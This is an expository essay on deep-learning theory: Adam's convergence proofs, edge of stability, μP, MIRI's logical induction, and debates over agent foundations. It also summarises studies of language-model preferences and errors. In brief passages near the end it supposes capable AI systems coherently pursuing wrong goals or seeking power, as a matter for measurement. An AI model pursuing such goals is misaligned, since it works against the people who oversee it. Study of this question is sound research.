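In each cycle, Adam moves x up by about 0.68 step sizes, away from the best point, −1. With a step size of 0.01, it travels from −1 to +1, the worst point available, in about 880 rounds and stays there. Its average loss per round is then higher by about two thirds than it would be at −1. Plain gradient descent moves x down by one step size per cycle and reaches −1.

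Adam fails because the gradient of 3, which should determine the overall direction, inflates v as soon as it arrives, so Adam divides it by nearly 3. Two rounds later its effect on v has almost disappeared, and the gradient of −1 counts nearly in full. This also breaks Kingma and Ba's proof, which requires that √v/α never decrease, so that the effective step α/√v never grows. In the example, √v drops from 2.86 to 1.04 within two rounds.

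Reddi and colleagues also showed that for any fixed β₁ and β₂ with β₁ < √β₂, there is a convex problem on which Adam fails to converge to the optimum, even if the losses arrive in random order. They proposed a fix, AMSGrad, which divides by the square root of the largest v so far. In the example, the divisor then stays at 2.86, the three moves are −1.05, +0.35 and +0.35, and x goes down. Tran and Le (2019), in *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version*, found that AMSGrad's convergence proof was faulty because it treated hyperparameters as equal when they were not. They gave a new proof and another variant, AdamX.

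### Why engineers kept Adam

Adam remained in use despite these results. *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (Heilman and Mohanty, 2026) lists the published settings of four well-known language models. BERT used β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, while GPT-3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3 used β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95. All of these settings satisfy β₁ < √β₂, so the refutation covers them. AMSGrad had the better guarantee and did at least as well in Reddi and colleagues' preliminary experiments, but Adam is still more popular.

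One reason is that engineers' trust in Adam came from watching it reduce losses, not from the proof. The proof assumed convex losses, and a neural network's loss is not convex, so applying even a correct proof to networks would have required a false bridge assumption. If a run drifted the wrong way, as x does in the example, the loss curve would show it long before anyone relied on the network.

Another reason is that Reddi and colleagues fix β₁ and β₂ first and then construct a problem on which Adam fails with those settings, whereas an engineer starts with the problem and adjusts the settings to suit it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) point this out in *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules*. (This is Yushun Zhang, not the Zhang of the random-label experiments.) The example above supports their point. If C stays at 3, raising β₂ from 0.1 weakens the drift in the wrong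 direction and reverses it at about 0.47. With BERT's or GPT-3's settings, Adam moves x down by about 0.52 step sizes per cycle. To make Adam fail with a β₂ of 0.999, Reddi and colleagues' construction needs a slope on the order of a thousand that appears once in about a thousand rounds.

Zhang and colleagues turned this observation into a theorem. They consider a loss that is the average over n batches of data, and they don't require it to be convex. The gradients must not change too abruptly, and the batch gradients must satisfy

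Σ‖∇fᵢ‖² ≤ D₁‖∇f‖² + D₀,

where fᵢ is the loss on batch i, f is the average loss, and D₀ and D₁ are constants. If β₁ < √β₂ and β₂ exceeds a threshold that depends on the problem, Adam converges to points where the gradient is zero, provided D₀ = 0. That proviso is plausible for a network large enough to fit every example, because the batches then stop disagreeing at the solution. When D₀ is positive, Adam only gets near such points. When β₂ is too small, some problems in the same class send it off to infinity. Zhang and colleagues also trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with 2,500 combinations of β₁ and β₂. A high β₂ gave a low training error for almost every β₁, while a region where both were low had errors about 1.4 times as large.

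Their threshold for β₂ rises as batches get smaller, so the practical advice for engineers is to raise β₂ if Adam trains badly with small batches. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments on language models that support this advice. Reddi and colleagues had already said in their refutation that their example showed why a large β₂ is advisable.

Heilman and Mohanty have since extended the refutation to all values of β₁ and β₂. They use slopes of 2 + δ, −1 and −1, where δ is small and depends on the settings. Their argument also covers AdamW, the variant used to train Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3, and the newer optimizer Muon. The result is mathematically stronger than the one from 2018 but matters little in practice. At Adam's default settings of 0.9 and 0.999, Adam goes the wrong way only if δ is no more than about 0.00005, and the penalty for ending up at the wrong end of the interval is then less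 than 0.00004 per round. Heilman and Mohanty also say that Zhang and colleagues' proof of divergence has gaps and seems not to cover all the settings it claims, though they think it can be repaired.

On certain problems with random data, Adam typically converges to a zero of the "Adam vector field", according to *Unified convergence analysis for gradient descent optimization methods* (2026). This is roughly a point where Adam's rescaled steps cancel out, and the gradient of the loss need not be zero there. Heilman and Mohanty cite a 2025 theorem that, for a class of bowl-shaped losses, Adam finds the true minimum if and only if the distribution of the data is symmetric. Real data are seldom symmetric, so engineers are probably minimizing something slightly different from the loss they wrote down, though this doesn't seem to have caused them any harm.

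### Step sizes at the edge of stability

Zhang and colleagues compare their theorem to a classical one about gradient descent, which guarantees that for any sufficiently smooth loss, some range of step sizes will work, with the range depending on the loss's curvature. For example, the loss ½λx² has curvature λ and gradient λx, so each step of size η multiplies x by 1 − ηλ, and x shrinks only if λ is below 2/η. For a step size of 0.1, the limit is 20. With a curvature of 19, each step multiplies x by −0.9, so x changes sign at every step as it approaches the minimum at 0. With a curvature of 21, the factor is −1.1, and after 50 steps x is about 117 times as far from the minimum as when it started.

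The sharpness of a network's loss is its curvature in the direction where it curves most, given by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. If the sharpness is at most λ everywhere along a step, the step lowers the loss by at least η(1 − ηλ/2)‖∇L‖², which is positive when λ < 2/η. The classical approach is therefore to treat the maximum curvature as a fixed property of the problem and choose a small enough step size η.

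In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues measured the sharpness throughout training for three kinds of network on CIFAR-10. They computed each gradient from the whole training set to remove the noise from sampling batches. In run after run the sharpness climbed to 2/η, then hovered at or just above that value. A run with half the step size levelled off at twice the sharpness. The loss went up and down from step to step but fell over longer stretches. Cohen and colleagues named this regime the edge of stability.

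The theorem is still true, since it gives only a sufficient condition for the loss to fall at every step. But that condition fails during much of ordinary training, and the simple quadratic model wrongly predicts that training will diverge once it crosses the limit. The network's curvature also adjusts to the step size the engineer picked, whereas in the textbook picture the engineer picks a step size to suit the curvature.

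Alex Damian and colleagues explained in 2022 why the sharpness stops where it does. A loss with two weights, ½yx², shows the mechanism. It has a valley along x = 0, and its curvature in the x direction is y, so the walls get steeper as y increases. Suppose η is 0.1, y is 21 and x is 1. The curvature is over the limit of 20, so x swings from side to side with growing amplitude. But the gradient in the y direction is ½x², so the swings reduce y, and larger swings reduce it faster. After ten steps the amplitude has grown to 1.8, y has fallen to 19.9 and the swings begin to shrink. In a real network the sharpness then starts to climb again, and the cycle repeats.

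This effect depends on how the curvature changes, which is a third derivative of the loss, so a quadratic approximation misses it. Simon and colleagues describe how the explanation has developed since. In 2025 Cohen and colleagues split the path of the weights into a smooth average motion and an oscillation around it. The average motion follows the gradient of the loss plus a penalty on curvature, and the step size determines the strength of the penalty. Their equations closely track the whole course of training for several optimizers on realistic networks.

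These predictions came after the measurements that prompted them, but they are quantitative and experiments could have contradicted them. Proofs that sharpness rises on its own cover only deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear operations between their layers, and Simon and colleagues say that nobody has a quantitative explanation for realistic networks. Most of the results also assume gradients computed from the full training set, whereas engineers compute them from smaller batches.

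Theory has been more directly useful for adjusting step sizes to batch sizes. Engineers had a rule of thumb that if you double the batch size in gradient descent, you should also double the step size and take half as many steps. Theorists derived the rule by treating training as a smooth motion with random noise. In 2022 Sadhika Malladi and colleagues extended the argument to adaptive methods such as Adam and found that the step size should instead grow with the square root of the batch size. If you quadruple the batch size, you should therefore quadruple the step size in plain gradient descent but only double it in Adam.

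### Two infinite-width limits

Physicists derive the ideal gas law by letting the number of molecules go to infinity, and the law describes real gases well. Theorists have similarly tried letting the number of units in each layer of a network go to infinity.

Consider a network with a single hidden layer of N units, whose output is

f(x) = (1/√N) Σ aᵢφ(wᵢ·x),

where φ is a fixed nonlinear function and the weights aᵢ and wᵢ start out random. A sum of N random terms has a typical size of √N, so the factor 1/√N keeps the initial output at a moderate size. It also makes the gradient for each weight about 1/√N, so each weight moves by about that much in training. The output changes by a substantial amount because N small changes, each contributing about 1/N, add up. With 10,000 units, a typical weight moves by about a hundredth of its initial size. As N grows the movement of each weight shrinks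 to nothing, although the network as a whole still fits the data.

Arthur Jacot and colleagues worked out what follows from this in 2018. They defined the neural tangent kernel,

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′),

where the gradients are with respect to the weights. It measures how much a small training step on input x′ changes the output on input x. In the infinite-width limit the weights barely move, so the kernel stays as it was at the start. For squared error, training then reduces to a linear problem that theorists can solve exactly. They can say what the trained network computes and, given the structure of the data, how large its test error will be.

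The drawback is that the network learns no features. Its hidden units respond to each photograph just as they did when their weights were random, and training changes only how the network combines these responses. This makes it a kernel machine, the kind of method that LeCun thought hopeless for recognizing objects from raw pixels. Simon and colleagues note that the theory often greatly overestimates how much data a real network needs.

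Researchers can measure whether a finite network behaves like this. In 2019 Jaehoon Lee and colleagues trained convolutional networks on CIFAR images alongside their linear approximations. Diaz-Rodriguez, in *Position*, calls this a model of how to test idealized theory because its predictions were explicit. The two should agree early in training, agree better in wider networks, and diverge as features begin to change. The experiment confirmed the early agreement. The same year Lénaïc Chizat and colleagues trained a network of 200 hidden units to imitate one with three, multiplying its output by a constant. When the constant was 30, the loss fell while the weights hardly moved, but when it was 0.1, the weights grew and lined up with those of the three units being imitated. Whether a network learns features therefore depends on the size of its output as well as its width.

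Theorists can also take the infinite-width limit in a way that keeps feature learning. If the factor in front of the sum is 1/N instead of 1/√N, and the step size increases in proportion to N, each weight moves by an amount that doesn't shrink as the network widens. Each unit then has a negligible effect on its own, but the distribution of units changes deterministically during training. Physicists call such a description a mean-field theory. Several groups worked it out in 2018 for networks with one hidden layer, and by 2021 others, including Greg Yang and Edward Hu, had extended it to deeper networks.

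### μP and the transfer of hyperparameters

Yang and Hu considered every way of scaling the initial weights and step sizes by powers of the width. They found that every choice that lets the network train without blowing up falls into one of two classes. In one class, features stay fixed during training, as they do with the neural tangent kernel, and in the other they keep changing however wide the network is. The maximal update parametrization, or μP, is the choice under which every layer learns features as fast as it can without instability.

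Its best-known rule is that the step size α for hidden layers should fall in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of inputs to each unit. Adam changes each weight by about α, whatever the size of the gradient. A hidden unit multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If the weight changes line up with the inputs, their effects add up and the sum changes by about nα. Scaling α by 1/n keeps this change the same at every width. An engineer who makes the hidden layers 16 times as wide should therefore divide the step size for those layers by 16. The step size for the input layer stays the same, and another rule scales down the output.

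This matters because trying dozens of step sizes on a very large model is too expensive. Yang, Hu and colleagues tested the rules in 2022 by training transformers (the type of network behind current language models) of various widths on a small set of Wikipedia articles. As width increased, the best step size fell under the standard scaling but hardly changed under μP. With μP, an engineer could therefore find the best step size on a narrow model and use it on a wide one.

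They then applied the method to the version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion weights. They shrank its width from 4,096 to 256 to make a proxy model of about 40 million weights, and ran a random search for good hyperparameters on it. The full-sized model trained with those settings outperformed the published results for GPT-3 at that size, and the search used 7 per cent as much compute as training the large model once. Comparing a single run with somebody else's shows that the settings were good, but not that they were the best possible. The comparison across widths is better evidence for the theory.

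Even so, the theory does not fully explain why the method works. Simon and colleagues point out that a theorem about infinite width shows only that the best settings eventually stop changing as width increases. The method is useful because they stop changing at widths people can train in practice. In 2024 Lorenzo Noci and colleagues offered part of an explanation. They found that under μP the sharpness changes in nearly the same way during training at every width. Since sharpness limits the step size, the best step size should also be nearly the same. In 2025 Soufiane Hayou proved that under μP the best step size converges as width increases, but the proof covers only deep linear networks.

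Other researchers have questioned the assumption that weight changes line up with a layer's inputs. If the changes didn't line up at all, their effects would partly cancel, the sum would change by about √n·α, and a network 16 times as wide would need a step only 4 times smaller. In 2024 Katie Everett and colleagues trained tens of thousands of models, the largest with 26.8 billion weights, under four scalings and different assumptions about alignment. They found that hyperparameters could transfer under all four scalings, including μP, and that the standard scaling did better than μP when each layer had its own suitable step size.

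Atli Kosson and colleagues measured the alignment directly in 2025. They found that in the kind of training used for language models, μP's assumption holds only briefly, at the start. For the rest of the run, weight decay keeps the changes in each layer comparable across widths. They argue that μP acts mainly as a warm-up (a period of small steps at the beginning), and that a modified warm-up schedule can largely replace it.

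If Kosson and colleagues are right, a theory led engineers to a useful rule that works for a different reason than the theory gives. That doesn't make the rule less useful at the widths and settings where people have tried it. But an engineer who wants to go beyond those, for example by training without weight decay, needs to know which explanation is correct. Experiments on the rule had not settled this, because they tested whether it worked and not whether the theory's assumption was true.

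### The dispute over a scientific theory

Simon and colleagues see results like these as the beginnings of a science they call learning mechanics, by analogy with the branches of physics. They want it to describe aggregate quantities such as loss and sharpness rather than individual weights, and to favor accurate average-case predictions that experimenters can check over rigorous worst-case bounds. They concede that theory still plays little part in everyday practice but expect this to change. They argue that practical success is recent, so there is far more to measure than before, and that established sciences took decades to develop.

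They are fairly open about what would count against them. Much of their programme rests on what they call the discretization hypothesis, that real networks are noisy approximations to infinite ones and that finite size saves resources but generally worsens performance. A general benefit of finite size that cannot be had any other way would refute it. They also name a challenge that no theory has yet met. The test loss of large models falls very regularly as a power of the amount of computation, data and weights, but nobody can reliably calculate the exponents in advance for realistic systems.

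*Quick Paper Review*, posted on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers publish, finds the paper's case that there will be some theory stronger than its case that the theory will be broad or useful, but is persuaded of neither. It calls the applications weak for a paper with such a confident title. The reviewer accepts μP as the notable exception, but says engineers could have found such rules by experiment or derived them from simple toy models. Deep learning engineers had also told the reviewer that academic theory of this kind was no use to them with large language models. The review calls learning mechanics "far less ambitious" than even moderate plans for understanding the internals of networks, since it doesn't try to identify the algorithm that any particular network has learned.

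The reviewer took some of this back within days, after reading more of the work on infinite width. μP, which the reviewer had seen as one brilliant person's isolated achievement, drew on earlier mean-field research into how signals pass through random networks. The reviewer now credited the field with cumulative progress and with predictions that held up in practice, but still thought that theorists were far from explaining why large networks generalize or which features they learn.

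Part of the disagreement is about what theory is for. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, judge an explanation largely by whether it helps people build better systems. Simon and colleagues advise newcomers to put understanding ahead of performance and not to force an engineering benefit into a scientific paper. The explanation of the edge of stability has improved understanding but has yet to be shown to help people build better systems. μP is useful in engineering, though researchers dispute the theoretical explanation for it.

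Simon and colleagues also hope that learning mechanics will provide rigorous foundations for AI safety, and on this point they and their reviewer disagree less than the exchange suggests. Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics, the study of a network's internal mechanisms to biology, and the study of its goals and personality to psychology. They place learning mechanics furthest from the study of goals and personality, and they expect it to help with safety largely by making the study of internal mechanisms more rigorous. The reviewer sees no prospect of using learning mechanics by itself to audit a particular model.

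## Logical induction and the theory of ideal agents

While Simon and colleagues start from existing networks, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, California, started from goals and reasoning. Its researchers asked how an ideal agent would think and choose, whatever hardware or training method produced it. An agent here is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. They called this work agent foundations, and it has involved less experimental work than any other line of alignment research.

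### What MIRI was looking for

In *Logical induction progress in AI alignment*, Critch (2016) presented logical induction as part of an effort to reason about highly advanced AI systems before they exist, to develop models of their safety and control. MIRI's researchers thought that existing theories of ideal reasoning left out things that any real agent has to do. The best-known theory, Marcus Hutter's AIXI, describes an agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its environment, gives more weight to simpler ones, and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, and it treats itself as outside the world it reasons about.

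A real AI system runs on a machine inside the world it reasons about. Other agents may predict it or copy it, which standard decision theory handles badly. It may have to decide whether to trust a successor more capable than itself. It also has limited time to think, so it will be unsure even about things that follow logically from what it already knows, a problem called logical uncertainty.

The practical argument was that designers who cannot describe how a system should reason will make many mistakes in building it. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, thought some mistakes that look small early on would make a system extremely hard to align later. He compared them to a choice made in the early 1970s by the designers of the programming language C, who marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of recording its length. This still causes security holes. Soares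 expected that understanding the basics would help with many kinds of failure at once, but he did not think the code of an advanced AI had to be free of bugs or proved safe.

### Prices on mathematical sentences

Suppose nobody has worked out the 87,653rd digit of π. A sensible person would put the chance that it is a 7 at about 10 per cent, but the laws of probability rule this out. They require a statement to be at least as probable as anything that implies it, and the axioms of arithmetic imply the digit's value. A perfect Bayesian reasoner must therefore be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

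In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues dealt with this by treating beliefs as prices in a stock market. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Each day the reasoner posts a price for every sentence in a formal language, and a price of 75 cents represents a probability of 75 per cent. Meanwhile, a slow deductive process publishes theorems. On day n, for example, it might publish every sentence that has a proof of at most n characters from the standard axioms of arithmetic.

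Traders buy and sell at the posted prices, and the reasoner has to accept every order. A trader is a rule that turns the day's number, n, and the history of prices into orders. It must run in time polynomial in n, such as n² or n³. Its orders must also change continuously with prices, so that a tiny change in price never makes it jump from buying to selling.

The criterion depends on an exact definition of exploitation. At the end of each day, we value the trader's cash and shares in every plausible world, meaning every assignment of true and false that is logically consistent with the theorems published so far. The trader exploits the market if these values, across all days and plausible worlds, never fall below some fixed level but have no upper limit.

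Suppose a reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader's worst valuation is a loss of $4.50 on day 9, when the published theorems don't yet rule out that the sentence is false. From day 10 onwards, each share is worth $1 in every plausible world. After 1,000 days he is $500 ahead, and his gains keep growing.

A trader can profit even if none of its shares ever pays out. Suppose the published theorems show that at least one of two sentences is true, though neither has a proof of its own. If their prices are 20 and 30 cents, ten shares of each cost $5 in total and are worth at least $10 in every plausible world.

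A market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it. This requirement is a weaker form of the one in an old argument for the laws of probability. That argument holds that anyone whose degrees of belief break those laws will accept a set of bets (a "Dutch book") that is certain to lose. Garrabrant and colleagues require protection only against betting strategies that an efficient algorithm could find.

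### What follows from the criterion

Most of the proofs show that if the prices lacked some desirable property, a trader could make money from the defect, which the criterion forbids. For example, if the price of a sentence went below 40 cents and above 60 cents infinitely often, a trader who never held more than one share could buy low and sell high, gaining at least 20 cents on every swing and never falling more than 40 cents behind. So the price must converge. Similar arguments show that the price of every provable sentence tends to $1, the price of every refutable one tends to zero, and the limiting prices obey the laws of probability.

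Logical inductors also anticipate proofs, which these limits don't require. A reasoner could eventually get the price of every provable sentence right by pricing everything at zero and raising a sentence's price to $1 when its proof appeared. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2 but takes longer and longer to run as its input grows, and no general proof of this pattern exists. The sentence "on input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2" is still quick to write down for each n. For large enough n, a logical inductor prices the nth sentence near $1 by day n, even if running the program on that input would take a million more days. If late digits of π look random to every efficient method, it also learns to price "the nth digit of π is a 7" at about 10 cents.

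The continuity requirement matters for self-referential sentences. Consider a sentence that is true if and only if its price today is below 50 cents. Below 50 cents it is worth $1 and traders should buy, while at 50 cents or above it is worthless and they should sell. If traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling, no price would balance the market. Because their orders change continuously with the price, there is always a price at which they neither buy nor sell. For a series of such sentences, one for each day, the prices approach 50 cents and fall slightly above or below it in a pattern that no efficient trader can predict.

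Philosophers and logicians had been listing properties like these since at least 1950, often without a way to combine them. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2016), Soares's announcement of the result, Scott Garrabrant found the criterion while trying to combine two of them, recognising patterns in what is provable and recognising statistical patterns such as those in the digits of π. The simple algorithms for each had seemed incompatible. One short definition yields both properties and about ten further groups of results, which is some evidence that it captures something real about good reasoning. Garrabrant and colleagues claim only that it captures part of good reasoning.

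### An algorithm nobody can use

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that logical inductors exist by giving an algorithm for one. On day n it does the following:

1. It takes the first n traders from a list that includes every efficient trader, and limits each one's losses to a fixed budget.
2. It combines them into a single large trader, giving those later in the list and those with bigger budgets exponentially smaller shares.
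3. It searches for prices at which the combined trader cannot gain more than 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whichever sentences turn out to be true.

The combined trader gains less than $1 in total over all days. If any single trader could exploit the market, its share of the combined trader's profits would grow without limit, which is impossible. So no efficient trader exploits these prices.

The third step is infeasible in practice. The algorithm tries one list of prices after another, and it checks each list against every way of assigning true and false to the sentences involved. For 100 sentences there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ assignments. Garrabrant and colleagues prioritized clear proofs over a fast algorithm, and they describe the result as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The algorithm also doesn't choose what to think about, so it is not yet an agent.

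A deeper obstacle would remain even with faster hardware or a cleverer search, because no computer can work out in general how long the price of a provable sentence will take to approach $1. Suppose a computer could name, for any sentence, a day after which the price would stay above 99 cents if the sentence were provable, and could do the same for every other target below $1. It could then decide whether any given sentence is provable by searching at the same time for a proof and for a price at or below one of the targets after the day named for it. One of these must turn up, because the price of an unprovable sentence always settles below $1. But logicians have known since the 1930s that no computer can decide provability in general.

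Another theorem in the paper makes testing even harder, because it shows that a logical inductor remains one if you change its prices on any finite number of days. A reasoner could therefore post nonsense for a million days and still satisfy the criterion, so no finite record of a system's beliefs can show whether it is a logical inductor. Unlike the frictionless ramp model, which can be corrected for friction, this theory has no correction for stopping after finitely many days, so its bridge assumption cannot be measured directly.

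Theorists can still test the criterion on paper by looking for a logical inductor that reasons badly, such as the one that outputs nonsense for a million days. They can also use the result to refute claims of impossibility, since a single example is enough and nobody has to run it. Gödel's incompleteness theorems limit what a formal system can prove about its own reliability, which made it doubtful that an idealised reasoner could coherently trust its own future conclusions. Logical inductors do trust their future beliefs more than their present ones.

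Soares also hoped logical induction might lead to new practical methods. Ray Solomonoff's earlier theory of prediction, on which AIXI rests, is uncomputable, but MIRI credits it with inspiring ensemble methods, which combine many predictors and work well in practice. Soares also suggested using logical induction to model human error. An AI system that watches someone make a losing chess move should not conclude that she wanted to lose, so it needs a model of a person who has not worked out all the consequences of her beliefs. Ten years later, no widely used machine learning method has come from logical induction.

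### Dewey's doubts and Soares's reply

In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led technical AI safety work at the Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder of such research, explained his doubts about the part of agent foundations that tries to describe ideal reasoning completely. He agreed with MIRI that AIXI and similar theories were unsatisfying and that advanced AI could be catastrophic. But he thought a mature version of the research had only about a 20 per cent chance of significantly helping people build aligned systems, assuming that little other alignment research took place. He lowered this to about 10 per cent when he allowed for other research.

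His main worry was the bridge assumption. He knew of no case in which a complete axiomatic description of an AI system had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in it. Even if a neural network that predicts its next input is in some sense approximating Solomonoff's ideal, that description might not help explain how the network works or fails. He thought the research was least likely to apply if advanced AI arrived soon and resembled the machine learning of the time. He also gave weight to the low interest among AI researchers, including outside reviewers of five of MIRI's papers. He thought it was more promising to train systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve.

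Dewey noticed a weakness in relying on other people's opinions. He believed that MIRI's work on decision theory was a significant advance, yet few professional philosophers had taken it up, which he attributed to social factors and poor communication. He thought these factors were less likely to explain the AI researchers' indifference, because he had talked at length with technical advisers he trusted. He still favoured some funding, since hardly anyone else would pay for the research. Later that year Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, partly because a respected machine learning researcher had reviewed logical induction very favourably.

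Soares replied that Dewey was looking at the wrong precedents. He said AIXI had little influence because it combined ideas that researchers already used. He considered the theories of Claude Shannon, Alan Turing and Thomas Bayes better precedents, because they gave engineers the right concepts even when nobody implemented them literally. He argued that any realistic AI system has to reason about logical facts as well as physical ones, and that designers who understand only reasoning about physical facts will rely on guesswork in important decisions.

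In 2018 Soares called this aim "deconfusion", by which he meant enabling people to think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense by accident. His colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrated it with a dialogue set in a world that has rockets but no theory of orbits. Researchers there study how to fire a cannonball so fast that it circles the Earth for ever. They do so because someone who cannot solve that problem is not ready to aim a rocket at the Moon, even though nobody plans to send a cannonball there.

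This answers the complaint that logical induction is too slow to run, because a thought experiment doesn't need to run. It also makes the programme harder to test. Engineers can find out within a few years whether a method works, but a concept may prove useful at any later date, so its defenders never have to concede that it has failed. Newton's cannonball was informative because the same law of gravity governs rockets. Dewey asked whether the same laws of reasoning govern trained networks, and Soares's examples do not show whether they do. The leading AI systems of 2026 are large neural networks trained largely on human text and feedback, which is the case Dewey thought least favourable to the research.

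### Altair and the role of experiments

The argument started again eight years later, when Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, tried to explain why researchers like him do no experiments. He wrote that it was hard even to think how experiments would be relevant to his work, and that being asked about them was like being asked why he hadn't soldered up a prototype. He spends his time reading mathematics, thinking, and trying to state and prove theorems. He says that powerful agents don't exist yet and that existing AI models don't display the phenomenon he wants to understand. He thinks he already has enough information about agents from living among them, but doesn't yet understand it. He compares his field to the theory of computation, which people developed without needing to experiment on transistors.

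An anonymous commenter replied that theories of agency can be tested on humans, who are generally intelligent and at least somewhat agentic, and on AI models, which are cheap to question repeatedly. If a theory explains nothing about either, the commenter asked, why expect it to apply to the first powerful AI systems, which will probably be messy too? The commenter also thought Altair was missing important data on how well the systems we care about fit the description of an agent.

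Altair replied that he had used "experiments" to mean something narrower than all contact with reality. He said he constantly worries about whether his assumptions match the world, and that he intends to apply his theory once he has one that makes strong claims. After more than three years he did not have such a theory, and he expected to need perhaps several more years. He told another commenter, who had compared the field to string theory, that he wants a theory that can make testable predictions about current and near-future systems. This is a reasonable position for someone at an early stage, but it is in tension with his statement that existing models don't display the phenomenon. If a finished theory will make predictions about existing models, their behaviour could help him choose between unfinished theories now.

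Cole Wyeth, another commenter, had made such a prediction. He expected language models to predict sequences drawn from Solomonoff's ideal distribution reasonably well without any further training, and he reported that they do. He called the connection very loose, and the example concerns Solomonoff's theory, not logical induction. But it shows that someone can derive an expectation about present systems from a theory of ideal reasoning and check it.

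### Turing, Galileo and selection effects

The anonymous commenter's broader objection was that success stories about pure thought are a biased sample, because people remember the elegant mathematics that later turned out to describe the world and forget the far larger amount that never did. Another commenter, aysja, replied with a list of concepts that came from philosophical or mathematical thinking, including Turing machines, information theory, Einstein's thought experiments and several of Galileo's ideas about motion. Aysja also pointed out that most experiments are forgotten too, and that a low success rate may be worth accepting if the successes are valuable enough.

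Aysja is right that the objection applies to both sides. A list of famous experiments is no fairer a sample than a list of famous theories. To compare the two approaches, somebody would have to count the failures of each and weigh the value of the successes, which none of the commenters did. But the anonymous commenter argued, without relying on such a count, that a high failure rate matters much less if failures are quick to recognise. When an experiment contradicts a theory, researchers learn that they should drop the theory, whereas somebody who only proves theorems can go on proving them whether or not they apply to anything.

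Most of aysja's examples fit this answer. Galileo reasoned about motion in his head, but he also timed balls rolling down ramps. Physicists accepted relativity after observations supported it. These cases help Altair's argument by showing that a good concept can come before the decisive experiment. They don't show that a field can do without experiments.

The Turing example is different, because computability theory did not need experiments to be right. Altair wrote that Turing was trying to understand computation so that people could build better computers. Two commenters doubted this, and one recalled from Andrew Hodges's biography that Turing was trying to solve a problem in pure mathematics. The title of Turing's 1936 paper supports them, since it names the problem of whether a mechanical procedure can decide which statements are provable. Altair said he was not very confident of his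 version. If the commenters are right, computability theory became useful to engineers without being designed for them. That would make it a poor precedent for a programme that has to produce something useful on purpose, and would strengthen the worry about selection effects.

Altair also cites nuclear physicists, who got the first reactions mostly right on the first attempt. Measurements helped them do so. Before starting the first reactor in 1942, Enrico Fermi's team built a long series of smaller uranium and graphite piles and measured how neutrons multiplied in them. None of these piles could sustain a chain reaction, so they also did not display the phenomenon of interest.

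Mateusz Bagiński, who was partly persuaded by Altair, thought nobody could tell yet whether a theory of agents would turn out like the theory of computation or like the study of complex systems. Researchers can learn a lot about computation by thought alone, but with complex systems they can prove some neat results and have to observe or simulate the rest.

### MIRI changes its strategy

MIRI itself had changed its priorities by then. It says it concentrated on agent foundations from 2013, shifted in 2017–2020 to what it called engineering-heavy alignment research, and then spent several years considering its options. Its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced that public communication and policy change were now its top priority, although it would still support some technical research. It had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful about an international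 agreement to halt the most advanced AI research for a very long time. At the end of that year, MIRI (2024) said it considered a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction extremely likely without a government effort of this kind.

MIRI attributes its withdrawal from agent foundations to lack of time. It doesn't claim to have found that the research was mistaken, and no experiment led to the decision. The withdrawal is therefore weak evidence against the theory, because MIRI would have made the same choice about a sound programme that was going slowly. Whether the theory was wrong or only too slow may not matter much to a funder, since a correct theory that arrives too late is no use either.

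### Do language models have consistent preferences?

Other researchers have since begun to collect the data that the anonymous commenter asked for. Much of the theory of ideal agents starts from a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. If an agent's choices between gambles satisfy a few consistency conditions, it behaves as though it assigns each outcome a number, called a utility, and picks the gamble with the highest average utility. One condition is that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C does not prefer C to A. Whether a given AI system meets these conditions is an empirical question.

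Mantas Mazeika, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) investigated it in *Utility Engineering*. They described pairs of outcomes to language models, asked which the model preferred, and repeated the question to estimate how often it chose each one. They then fitted a model in which every outcome x has an average utility μ and a variance σ², and the probability of choosing x over y is

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

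where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the average utilities are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, for example, the language model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time.

This description fitted more capable models better. Their preferences also formed circles less often, in fewer than 1 per cent of cases for the most capable. Deciding every comparison by coin toss would produce a circle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. The larger models usually assigned a gamble a utility close to the average utility of its possible results, as the theorem requires.

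So these models' stated preferences are far from random, and on this measure the bridge assumption became more accurate as models improved. But Mazeika and colleagues mostly measured answers to questions, and a model that answers consistently may not act to bring about what it says it prefers. Its consistency could come from imitating the people who wrote its training text. Models' answers also depend on which option comes first, so the researchers asked each question in both orders and combined the answers. A model that always picked the first option would therefore count as indifferent. This is defensible, but it turns one kind of inconsistency into a preference that a utility function can represent.

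A good fit to a utility function does not show that the function is dangerous either. A model that always preferred to do what its users asked would fit one very well. The theorems about power-seeking need further assumptions about which goals an agent has.

### Are errors becoming more coherent?

Alexander Hägele, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2026) measured consistency in another way in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They wanted to know whether capable systems will fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They gave a model the same task many times and split its error into two parts. For a task with a numerical answer, the average squared error is

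(average answer − right answer)² + variance of the answers.

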